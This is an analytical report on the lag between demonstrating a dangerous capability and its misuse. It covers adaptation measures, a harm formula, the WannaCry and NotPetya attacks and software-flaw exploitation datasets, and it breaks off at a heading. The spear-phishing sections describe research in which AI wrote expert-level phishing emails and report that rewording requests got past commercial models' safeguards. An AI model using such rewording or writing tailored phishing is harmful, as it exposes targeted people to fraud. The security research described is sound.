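# The delay between a dangerous capability and its harmful use, and how society's capacity to respond affects the harm

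## How a dangerous capability turns into harm, and what delays it

A dual-use technology can be used to help or to harm. Software that finds flaws in other software helps engineers repair those flaws and criminals exploit them. A company that makes DNA to order supplies vaccine researchers, and might one day supply someone who wants to build a pathogen. Image generators illustrate advertisements and also produce fake nude pictures of real people. How much damage such a technology does depends on whether people get hold of it, decide to misuse it, and overcome the obstacles in place by then.

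The misuse lag is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its first known harmful use, and it can last days or decades. What a society can do in that time depends on its response capacity, which is the people, institutions, rules and equipment it uses to prevent, block or repair the harm from a given misuse. The realised harm is the damage that occurs, which may be a small fraction of what the capability would allow or close to all of it. Public health officials and computer security engineers have dealt with this problem for a long time. It became a concern in AI policy more recently, as powerful models became cheaper to build and harder to keep from people who would misuse them.

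### The steps between invention and damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from a dangerous capability to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. It illustrates the later steps with spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent email tailored to one recipient.

Development happens when somebody builds a language model that can write spear-phishing emails. Diffusion follows as the model becomes available to various users. Use begins when a cybercriminal has the model write these emails, hoping to reach sensitive information on a company's systems. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets in. The impact is what follows. In this example, the company makes weapons, and the criminal sells its files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, so more people die.

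The five steps can also apply outside AI, for example to a leaked hacking tool or a published laboratory method. Analysts can partly choose where to draw the boundaries between steps. An analyst who cares about break-ins in general can treat the break-in as the initial harm, then list several uses that lead to it, such as phishing or a disloyal employee, and several impacts that result from it.

Governments and companies can intervene before any of the steps. A developer may decide not to build a model with a certain ability, train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or offer it only through an interface that the developer monitors. Bernardi and colleagues call these interventions capability-modifying, because they change which capabilities exist or who can use them. They argue against relying on these interventions alone because the cost of reaching a given level of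 performance keeps falling, which increases the number of developers to supervise. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Restricting a model's help with virology to stop terrorists also denies that help to students.

The remaining measures are forms of adaptation, which means changing society to reduce the harm from a capability without changing how the capability develops or spreads. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation takes three forms, depending on which step towards harm it comes before.

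**Avoidance** happens before the harmful use, by making it harder to attempt or less attractive than the alternatives. For example, a company can make its staff's names and contact details difficult to find, so that criminals can't easily write to them. Criminal penalties are also a form of avoidance, because although courts impose them after a crime, they deter other people who are considering the same crime.

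**Defence** is meant to stop an attempt from succeeding if someone makes one. The company trains its staff to recognise phishing, installs software that warns of suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

**Remedy** limits the harm after a break-in. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government may give engineers who know how the weapon works reasons not to work for the foreign state, since stolen drawings are often of little use without that knowledge.

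The scheme sorts measures without ranking them, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any of their examples works. Later experiments bear on two of the defences, staff training and email filtering. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing rated emails that a language model had personalised using public social media data. They found the emails realistic and not very suspicious, and they tended to be less suspicious of the more personalised ones (rank correlation −0.49). The study measured ratings rather than clicks, but its results give reason to doubt how well staff training can protect against such emails. Software did better in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails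 and raised no false alarms, but the test set held only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how often such a filter would block ordinary email.

### Four dates that people confuse

Arguments about whether society "had time" to respond often go wrong because the two sides count from different dates. Four dates matter: when someone first demonstrates the capability, when people who might misuse it get access, when someone first misuses it, and when large-scale misuse begins.

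Phishing is an example of the delay between a dangerous capability and its harmful use. Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. Of those who received an ordinary phishing message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for messages written by human experts, and also 54% for messages from an AI tool that researched each target, wrote the email and sent it with no human help. A year earlier, several studies had found that AI needed human help to match the experts. The groups had about 25 people each, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 12% and 54% is wide. December 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for the first demonstration of fully automated spear phishing at expert level.

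The study's publication date is a poor guide to when the capability became available. The researchers had built their own tool, but it used commercial models that were already on sale, and simply rewording the requests got round the models' safeguards. A competent criminal could have built something similar before the study came out. Zero-days are a starker example, because attackers use these software flaws before anyone has publicly disclosed them.

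A demonstration can also lag behind the capability. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova) simulates evaluators with limited resources and computes how late they detect that AI has crossed a set threshold. One reason for the delay is that testers may not know how to draw an ability out of a model. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that a failed test does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers used the wrong prompt or too few tools.

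Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions that roughly match the dates: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it compared with the alternatives, and whether anyone is observed doing it. The answer to the second question explains many of the gaps between demonstration and misuse. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little if an ordinary web search gives the same ones, and a criminal who has a cheap tool that works will not switch to an expensive, unreliable one.

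The recorded date of a first misuse is the date of the first case that somebody noticed and reported. Criminals and spies hide what they do, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones. If they do, collecting more public reports will not remove the bias. A phishing email need not carry any sign that a language model wrote it, so we may never know when a criminal first used one. Analysts can also miss the end of the delay for one misuse because they are watching for another. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals, including people trading images of child sexual abuse, did use encryption to escape detection.

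Besides motivated people, misuse at scale generally needs tools that unskilled people can use, and often a business to sell them. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that generated tens of millions of emails and worked by subscription, so its customers did not have to write the software themselves.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. If the people who gain access do not misuse the capability, the buffer can end long before the misuse lag does. If a small group with early access misuses it, the buffer can end well after the lag.

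### Putting numbers on the harm

A simple formula connects the three forms of adaptation with time. Take a period and divide it into months. In each month, multiply the number of attempts by the share that succeed and by the damage per success, then add up the months:

**Harm = sum over all months of (attempts × share that succeed × damage per success)**

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that succeed, and remedy reduces the damage from each success. Total harm is the product of these three factors, so modest measures have a larger combined effect than one might expect. For example, halving each factor leaves an eighth of the harm.

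Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate the expected economic damage per year from nine kinds of cyberattack. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, which gives four factors. For seven of the nine kinds, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for the rise. Nine human experts provided the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing experts provided the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success. Anyone who applies the formula to a real case will have the same difficulty,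 because attempts are the factor that outsiders see least.

Phishing is an example of avoidance that has been measured at least in part. The phishing service Tycoon2FA sent an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. After an operation to disrupt the service, its volume had dropped by 92% by the end of June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). That is a large cut in one supplier's attempts, but it is weaker evidence about phishing as a whole, because customers who move to a rival service still make attempts that a count of Tycoon2FA's messages misses.

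An invented example shows how a delay affects the total loss. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month once they start, 20% succeed when nobody defends against them, and each success costs 1 million. Without any defence, the losses are 20 million a month. Suppose also that a defence programme begins on the day someone first demonstrates the capability, and that the share of otherwise successful attacks it blocks rises linearly from zero to 90% over the first 12 months, then stays at 90%.

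If misuse starts three months in, the programme already blocks 22.5%, and damage starts at 15.5 million a month and falls steadily to 2 million a month by month 12. Damage totals about 79 million over those nine months and 24 million over the next twelve, or about 103 million by month 24. If misuse starts in month 12 instead, the defence is already complete, and the total is 24 million.

The table compares these totals with those for two alternatives, one with no defence and one in which the same 12-month programme starts only when the attacks begin.

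| Invented example: damage over 24 months, in millions | Misuse starts in month 3 | Misuse starts in month 12 | Monthly damage at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence programme | 420 | 240 | 20 |
| Programme starts when the capability is shown | 103 | 24 | 2 |
| Programme starts when misuse starts | 150 | 132 | 2 |

With no defence (the first row), the later start appears to reduce damage by 180 million, but only because the count stops at month 24. Once the attacks begin, they cause 20 million in damage a month in either case, and they continue after the count ends. A fairer comparison counts the first 21 months of misuse, whenever it starts. The damage is then 420 million for both starting dates without a programme, and 150 million for both with a programme that waits for the first attack. The extra nine months reduce the damage only if the programme starts at once, to 42 million from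 the 103 million expected with the earlier start.

Delay therefore lowers harm only if society uses the time to prepare. Postponement alone still has some value, since nobody is attacked during a nine-month delay, but it doesn't help the people attacked afterwards. Smoking is a real example of time that went largely unused. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures to reduce it came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

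In the example, attackers never react to the defence, which favours the defender. Real attackers may switch to weaker targets or try more often. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, which gives attackers a strong reason to send more of it. A tenfold rise in attempts would cancel the benefit of a defence that blocks 90% of them. The formula also uses averages, which are misleading when a single event can do most of the damage. For a pandemic pathogen, the number of attempts is close to zero and the damage per success is enormous, so a small error in estimating the number of attempts outweighs everything else in the calculation.

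### Resilience, and how little of it has been tested

Policy documents call a society's readiness "resilience", but they define it in different ways. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, meaning the ability to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly as a society's ability to resist a shock from AI, keep working while it lasts, recover afterwards, and change so that the next one does less damage. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes indicators for measuring these capacities, distinguishes short-term coping with a disruption from longer-term adjustment to future ones. The two can conflict, since coping tends to preserve a system as it is and adapting may require changing it. All of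 these uses fit a definition of resilience as the capacity to adapt to, absorb and recover from harm.

A society can be strong in one part of its response to harm and weak in another. A hospital with backup generators will withstand an attack on the power grid even if its staff don't know how to prevent the next one. Parts of a society also depend on each other in ways that planners miss. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work.

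Critics object that the term can shift responsibility from those who release a technology to those who must live with it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have also used the term in promotional material and in arguments against regulation, but they keep it and ask what the companies themselves contribute. The objection is a strong one, because analysing adaptation means holding development and diffusion fixed to see what else can be done, and it is easy to start treating them as fixed in fact.

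The larger problem is that there is little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyberattack are relatively mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. A measure that suits one country may also fail in another with a different language, different institutions or less money. The benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

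Interest in societal resilience has still grown. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made it a separate pillar of its research agenda, beside risk assessment, development and control, on the grounds that the growth in misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This is a reason to test resilience measures, but it is not yet evidence that they work.

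### Why a long lag is hard to read

If no attack is recorded in the ten years after a dangerous capability is demonstrated, good defences could be the reason. The attack could also be hard to carry out, if the published method leaves out skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. Or very few people may want to carry it out, because the weapon suits no one's purposes or would kill people on the attacker's own side as well as the enemy.

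In the formula, defences and difficulty both lower the share of attempts that succeed, while a lack of willing people lowers the number of attempts. Records of attempts may therefore help show which of the three is preventing harm. Effective defences should leave records of blocked messages, refused orders and arrests. Difficulty should leave records of people who tried and failed without being stopped. If nobody wanted to cause harm, there should be no records at all. But a lack of records is consistent with all three explanations, because people who expect to be caught or to fail often do not try.

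What would end the delay depends on what causes it. If defences cause it, a budget cut can end it when the people who ran them leave. If the harm is difficult to carry out, a better tool can end the delay, including an AI model that supplies the missing skill. If the only protection is that nobody has wanted to cause the harm, one new group with different aims is enough to end it.

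## WannaCry and NotPetya: attacks after the fix was available

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released an update that repaired a serious flaw in Windows. Attackers used the flaw in WannaCry 59 days after the update and in NotPetya 105 days after it, and both attacks spread around the world. Most users could install the update for free, but many organisations had not finished doing so when the attacks began.

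### From secret tool to public weapon

The flaw was in the part of Windows that lets office computers share files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and take control of other people's computers remotely. In the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, former employees said the agency had relied on the tool for more than five years.

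A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and hinted at what it had. By the blog emptywheel's (2017) calculation, the NSA knew for at least 96 days that the group could publish the files at any moment. Early in 2017 the agency told Microsoft about the flaw, and the March update followed. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. According to a description quoted by Snopes (2017), the release also included a program for loading and running the tools, which saved users the work of building one.

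The first known criminal use of the exploit came within about two weeks of the leak, well before WannaCry. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reported that the security firm Proofpoint had found attackers using the exploit in April to make other people's computers generate a cryptocurrency, and that this operation may have been larger than WannaCry. It drew little attention, probably because the hijacked computers kept working.

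| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the update | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| By the end of April | Criminals use it to generate cryptocurrency | 47 at most |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

### How a self-spreading attack works

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each infected machine searched for others that accepted file-sharing messages and sent them a message that exploited the flaw and made them run a copy of the worm. The worm also encrypted the files on each machine so the owner could not read them, and displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin.

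The chief information officer for England's health and care system concluded that WannaCry more likely got in through file-sharing connections that organisations had left open to the internet than through phishing emails, the route many people had first assumed (Smart, 2018, *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*). Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported more than 230,000 infected computers in at least 150 countries within a day.

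Updating even some computers can greatly slow a worm. Suppose each infected computer infects two new ones every hour. Infections triple hourly, so one becomes about 59,000 in ten hours. If half the computers have the update, each infected machine infects only one more per hour on average, and ten hours produce about 1,000 infections, 98% fewer. The gain shrinks if the worm runs long enough, since it eventually reaches every exposed machine, but a slower worm gives people more time to stop it. An organisation that delays the update also puts others at risk, because its infected machines can spread the worm to them.

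### Why so many machines were still exposed

The best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS). Most of its infected devices used Windows 7, for which the March update was available. People often blame the NHS's losses on Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft had stopped updating. XP ran on about 5% of NHS computers and equipment at the time, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, gives it a small role in the losses.

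Fear of disruption was a more common reason. Smart found that over half of local NHS organisations said they had failed to install updates when required because they worried about how downtime would affect patient care. Taking a computer out of service on a busy ward disrupts care immediately, whereas an attack was only a possibility. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) notes that many companies also reportedly put off updates in case they interfere with other software.

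Hospitals could not update some equipment themselves. Certain MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturers could change the software. NHS bodies complained that the manufacturers were slow to help. A hospital could still have protected a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, but staff would then have had to move the images by hand.

The warnings were not binding. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, emailed trusts (the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances) about the update in mid-March and again in late April. It had no power to order trusts to act, and nobody had a formal way to check whether they had. The US government's notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), likewise only "encourages" users to install the update.

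Inspections before the attack had suggested that advice alone would not be enough. NHS Digital offered trusts a voluntary inspection of their computer security, and by 12 May it had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, none of which passed. It later concluded that the organisations following its advice were mostly those whose security was already fairly good, while the vulnerable ones did little.

A trust's size may have mattered more than the general quality of its management. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. Some had grown through mergers and were struggling to combine several sets of computers running different versions of Windows. Inspectors had rated leadership as inadequate at 12% of the infected trusts and 7% of the others. The National Audit Office saw no clear relationship, though the inspectors had not been looking at computer security.

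### The harm to patients and hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts and locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or depended on data from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices, about 8% of all practices. Five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere.

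NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the total at about 19,494 from the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones, but never counted them all. Hospitals cancelled urgent appointments for at least 139 people with possible cancer. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones before, during and after the week of the attack. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. Across the country, the week looked fairly normal, partly because other hospitals took in the diverted patients.

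Deaths in emergency departments did not rise detectably, but the analysis could have missed an increase of perhaps a third. Trusts averaged 0.3 such deaths a day, and the margin of error on the comparison was about 0.1 either way. The analysis also left out deaths on the wards and any later effects of delayed treatment. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

They valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The Department of Health and Social Care had estimated lost output at about £19 million, assuming that the attack disrupted 1% of all NHS services, including general practice. It added £73 million for recovering data and restoring systems. If those figures are roughly right, the recovery cost nearly four times the value of the lost output. Wheeler and Alderdice's *Cyber Collateral* puts the worldwide cost of WannaCry at up to $4 billion.

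### The kill switch

WannaCry's makers had programmed the worm to try to contact a particular internet domain before locking a machine, and to go ahead only if nothing answered. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated the domain. The worm could still reach new machines after that, but it no longer locked them.

Whether a hospital suffered seems to have depended on a difference of a few hours. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, Midlands or east of England, and NHS England believes the worm reached them earlier in the day. Over the next four months, officials found 92 more organisations whose computers were contacting the domain. Some were probably doing so as part of their security work, but others may have had the worm and escaped damage because of the researcher. It also helped that the attack came on a Friday, because most general practices close at weekends.

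The NHS was exposed to much more harm than was recorded. Ghafur and colleagues estimated that the lost activity would have been worth £35 million if every trust had suffered as the infected ones did. That figure is probably too low, because hospitals would have had no working neighbours to send their patients to.

### NotPetya and the machines that had the update

NotPetya began on 27 June in Ukraine. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used to file taxes. They used it to deliver a program that looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The program kept no record of the keys needed to unlock the files, so paying the ransom could not bring them back. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

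Installing the March update on most machines did not keep a company safe. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool hackers already used to read passwords from a computer's memory. It could enter a machine without the update through EternalBlue, collect an administrator's password there, and use that password to log in to updated machines, so one computer without the update could expose thousands of others. Even updating every machine would not have ruled out an infection, because NotPetya could also enter through the accounting program. Companies also needed to limit what administrators' passwords gave access to and to keep parts of their networks separate. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to each other.

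Other companies lost far more. The drug maker Merck reported costs of $670 million and could not fill some vaccine orders. The delivery company FedEx lost $400 million, and the shipping firm Maersk lost $300 million. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while its staff handled most of the usual cargo by hand.

Estimates of NotPetya's total cost vary widely. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. They identified eight, which together reported about $1.8 billion in costs. They then used supply-chain records to find those firms' customers, whose profits had also fallen, and put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion. That figure comes from a 2021 revision, which roughly halved the original estimate of $15 billion that Roland (2020) reported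 in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*.

The most commonly quoted estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion worldwide. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance, tried to reconstruct it from public figures in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and could trace only about $4.9 billion to known victims. That sum includes up to $560 million for Ukraine, a figure that is weakly supported too. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces it to a remark by the country's finance minister, who offered 0.5% of national output as the "boldest" assumption. NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but the total is uncertain.

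### Keeping a flaw secret

EternalBlue caused this damage after a government had known about the underlying flaw for years. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of cruise missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in directing attention away from its own faulty product, but others made the same argument. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier points out that critical American systems ran the same software, so the NSA was leaving its own country exposed.

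The main argument for secrecy is that EternalBlue was an exceptionally good source of intelligence, and disclosing the flaw would have ended that. Secrecy also does the public little harm if nobody else knows of the flaw, and there is some evidence that nobody did. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counted five serious Windows zero-days in the leaked files, and apparently nobody else had independently discovered four of them, including the one behind EternalBlue. But a rival spy agency that found one would have kept quiet too. The argument also depends on the NSA keeping its tools safe, and the agency had several serious security breaches during those years.

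US officials have a procedure for weighing these considerations, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Outsiders do not know whether every flaw goes through it, or whether officials revisit old decisions. Revisiting the decision would have been worthwhile here, because each breach made a leak more likely.

The agency's warning, once it came, enabled Microsoft to release the update a month before the leak. But it did not make clear to users how urgent the matter was. The American notice in March did not mention a stolen government tool. A blunter notice might have persuaded hospital managers to accept some downtime, though it could also have helped attackers work out where to look.

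Disclosure several years earlier would probably have prevented much of the harm, because even organisations that never install updates eventually buy new computers, which would have come with the fix. A few more weeks in 2017 would have prevented much less. Every English trust had the same 59 days to install the update, a margin that has become rare since 2018. The infected trusts had left machines without the update or on versions of Windows too old to receive it. After the attack, technicians rebuilt and updated 95% of the 595 infected general practices in five days. They had emergency staffing and didn't have to worry about downtime, since the computers were already out of use. NotPetya's victims had 46 more days than WannaCry's, and worldwide news coverage to prompt them, yet some of their machines still lacked the update and were vulnerable to EternalBlue.

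## The time between disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation, 2018 to 2026

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Researchers have since tried to measure the time to exploit for thousands of other flaws, counting from a flaw's public disclosure to its first recorded use in an attack. In the best-known series, the median fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025. A study from November 2026 gives a median of 298 days. The figures differ because the two projects count different flaws and use different dates for the first attack.

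### What the datasets measure

The date a flaw was disclosed is easier to find than the date it was first exploited. Most publicly known flaws receive a CVE number, an identifier in a shared international list, and researchers usually count from the day the CVE record appeared. Attackers don't announce when they first use a flaw, so researchers mostly date exploitation using catalogues of flaws with confirmed attacks, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several companies keep. Often the only date in a catalogue is the day its staff listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack.

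The series that reaches zero comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp, security chief at the software company Sysdig. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives the series' medians for a version with 3,549 flaw-exploit pairs. The yearly table in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* covers 3,515 pairs, grouped by the year in the CVE number. The last column below is the number of flaws multiplied by the share exploited on or before the day of disclosure.

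| Year in CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median days to exploit | Share exploited by day of disclosure | Number exploited by that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 52 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% | 65 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% | 83 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 151 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% | 153 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% | 261 |
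| 2026 (to May) | 44 | 0 | 68% | 30 |

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, publishes an average instead of a median. The average fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, according to Zafran, a security company that reproduced the series from Mandiant's 2026 report. A negative average means that the attacks before the starting date preceded it by more days in total than the later attacks followed it.

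VulnCheck, a company whose catalogue is one of the Clock's sources, groups flaws by the date it listed them. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median delay of 80 days for the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

The 298-day figure comes from *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), a study from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. It uses public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws, with every date traced to its source record.

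| Source | Starts at | Ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest date from catalogues of exploited flaws, or public exploit code for some older flaws | Median 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Mandiant, via Zafran | Release of the fix | First known attack | Average from 63 days to below 0 |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median 80 days (listed in early 2026) |
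| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Earliest recorded disclosure | Earliest dated evidence of an attack, usually a catalogue listing | Median 298 days, positive intervals only |

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts exploited flaws rather than the days between disclosure and exploitation. Between January and August 2026, it found 141 flaws that were newly disclosed and already in use by attackers, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

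### How the same kind of lag can be zero or 298 days

The Luxembourg median covers only the 2,389 flaws whose first recorded attack came after disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report separately on 69 flaws with evidence of an attack a median of 4.3 days before disclosure. Adding those 69 would barely change the overall median, so leaving them out does not explain the figure.

The more important difference is that the Luxembourg figure pools flaws of every age, while the Clock gives a separate median for each year. Across all nine of the Clock's groups, attackers exploited about 37% of the flaws by the day of disclosure, so the pooled median would be above zero.

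Of the 3,756 exploitation dates used as end dates in the Luxembourg data, 2,488 are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, or copies of those dates. Only 875 are first detections by decoy computers that record attacks. The 298 days therefore mostly measure how long a catalogue's staff took to list a flaw, and the attacks themselves probably began sooner.

Catalogues can distort the early years even more. CISA launched its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws. A flaw disclosed on 1 July 2018 and listed that day would show a lag of 1,221 days, even if attackers had used it within a week. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 exploitation dates that fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, and removed them from their intervals. The Clock instead uses an earlier date from a database of public exploit code where it can, but publishing exploit code is different from using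 it in an attack. Part of the 771 days for 2018 may therefore be time that passed before a catalogue existed to record the exploitation.

The Luxembourg team made a similar mistake at first. In an early run, 40% of its exploitation dates were actually the dates on which somebody published exploit code. Correcting them cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Later the team found that one catalogue had filled in 375 missing listing dates with the CVE record's publication time, to the second. Using those dates would have raised the number of flaws counted as exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

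The Clock's figures also vary between versions. Its median for 2021 is 68 days in the table above but 84 days in the release described by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Its average for 2025 was 21 days in a May 2026 audit, but *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) gives it as one week. An earlier version used the date when demonstration code appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the exploit date for any flaw. According to *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a critique on jericho.blog, the project covers only a tiny fraction of all known flaws.

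It is more useful for defenders to know whether a fix existed when the attacks began. This can rarely be determined from public records, because only 15.7% of the 3,758 flaws had dated evidence of a fix. Where Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could establish the order and no backlog was involved, the fix came first for 307 flaws and the evidence of attack came first for 59. In those 59 cases, the fix followed a median of 7.6 days later. Late catalogue listings make fixes look earlier relative to attacks than they were, so 307 is probably too high.

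### Why recent years look faster than they are

Even if every date were exact, recent delays would look too short, because slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed each year, 50 of them within 10 days and 50 after 700 days or more. For an old year, all 100 are on record, and if the fiftieth flaw took 10 days and the fifty-first took 700, the median is 355 days. For a year whose flaws were all disclosed between 10 and 700 days ago, only the 50 fast ones are on record, so the median is at most 10 days.

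In a second group of flaws, disclosed 100 days ago, attackers have exploited only the fast half so far. If those attacks are spread evenly over the first 10 days, the median delay is 5 days. A chart of the two groups would show the median falling from 355 days to 5, even though attackers behaved identically in both. Once attackers exploit the slow half, about two years after disclosure, the recent group's median rises to 355 days.

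The Clock's 2026 group is an extreme case. In May it held 44 flaws, none of which could have shown a lag of much more than four months. But of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years. The Clock counts those flaws under 2022 or earlier, so they raise the medians of those years and can never affect the median for 2026. This is largely why VulnCheck's catalogue can have a median of 80 days while the Clock, which draws on it, has a median of zero.

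A fixed window solves this problem. An analyst chooses a period, such as 31 days, counts the flaws in each group that attackers exploited within it, and leaves out any group that hasn't yet had the full 31 days. In the invented example, the count is 50 every time, which correctly shows no change.

VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 that were exploited within 31 days of disclosure, against 196 and 194 for the comparable groups of 2024 and 2025. The 2026 count may still rise a little, because the 31-day window for flaws disclosed in June was still open at the end of that month. Meanwhile, the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months, so any given flaw was less likely to be exploited quickly.

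A count of flaws exploited within 31 days of disclosure stays the same if attackers who used to need 20 days now need two. Counts for several windows of different lengths would show the change. The last column of the Clock's table in effect counts the flaws exploited on or before the day of disclosure, and it rises from 52 for 2018 to 298 for 2024. So either attackers or the people who maintain the catalogues have become faster.

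Other counts are mixed. Rapid7 (2026), a security firm, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, however, Rapid7 (2026) counted about 40 newly exploited flaws, roughly the same as before, although the number of serious flaws disclosed had doubled in a year to 8,539. Attackers have probably become somewhat quicker since 2018, but the evidence does not come close to showing a fall from two years to zero.

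### How much of the fall AI explains

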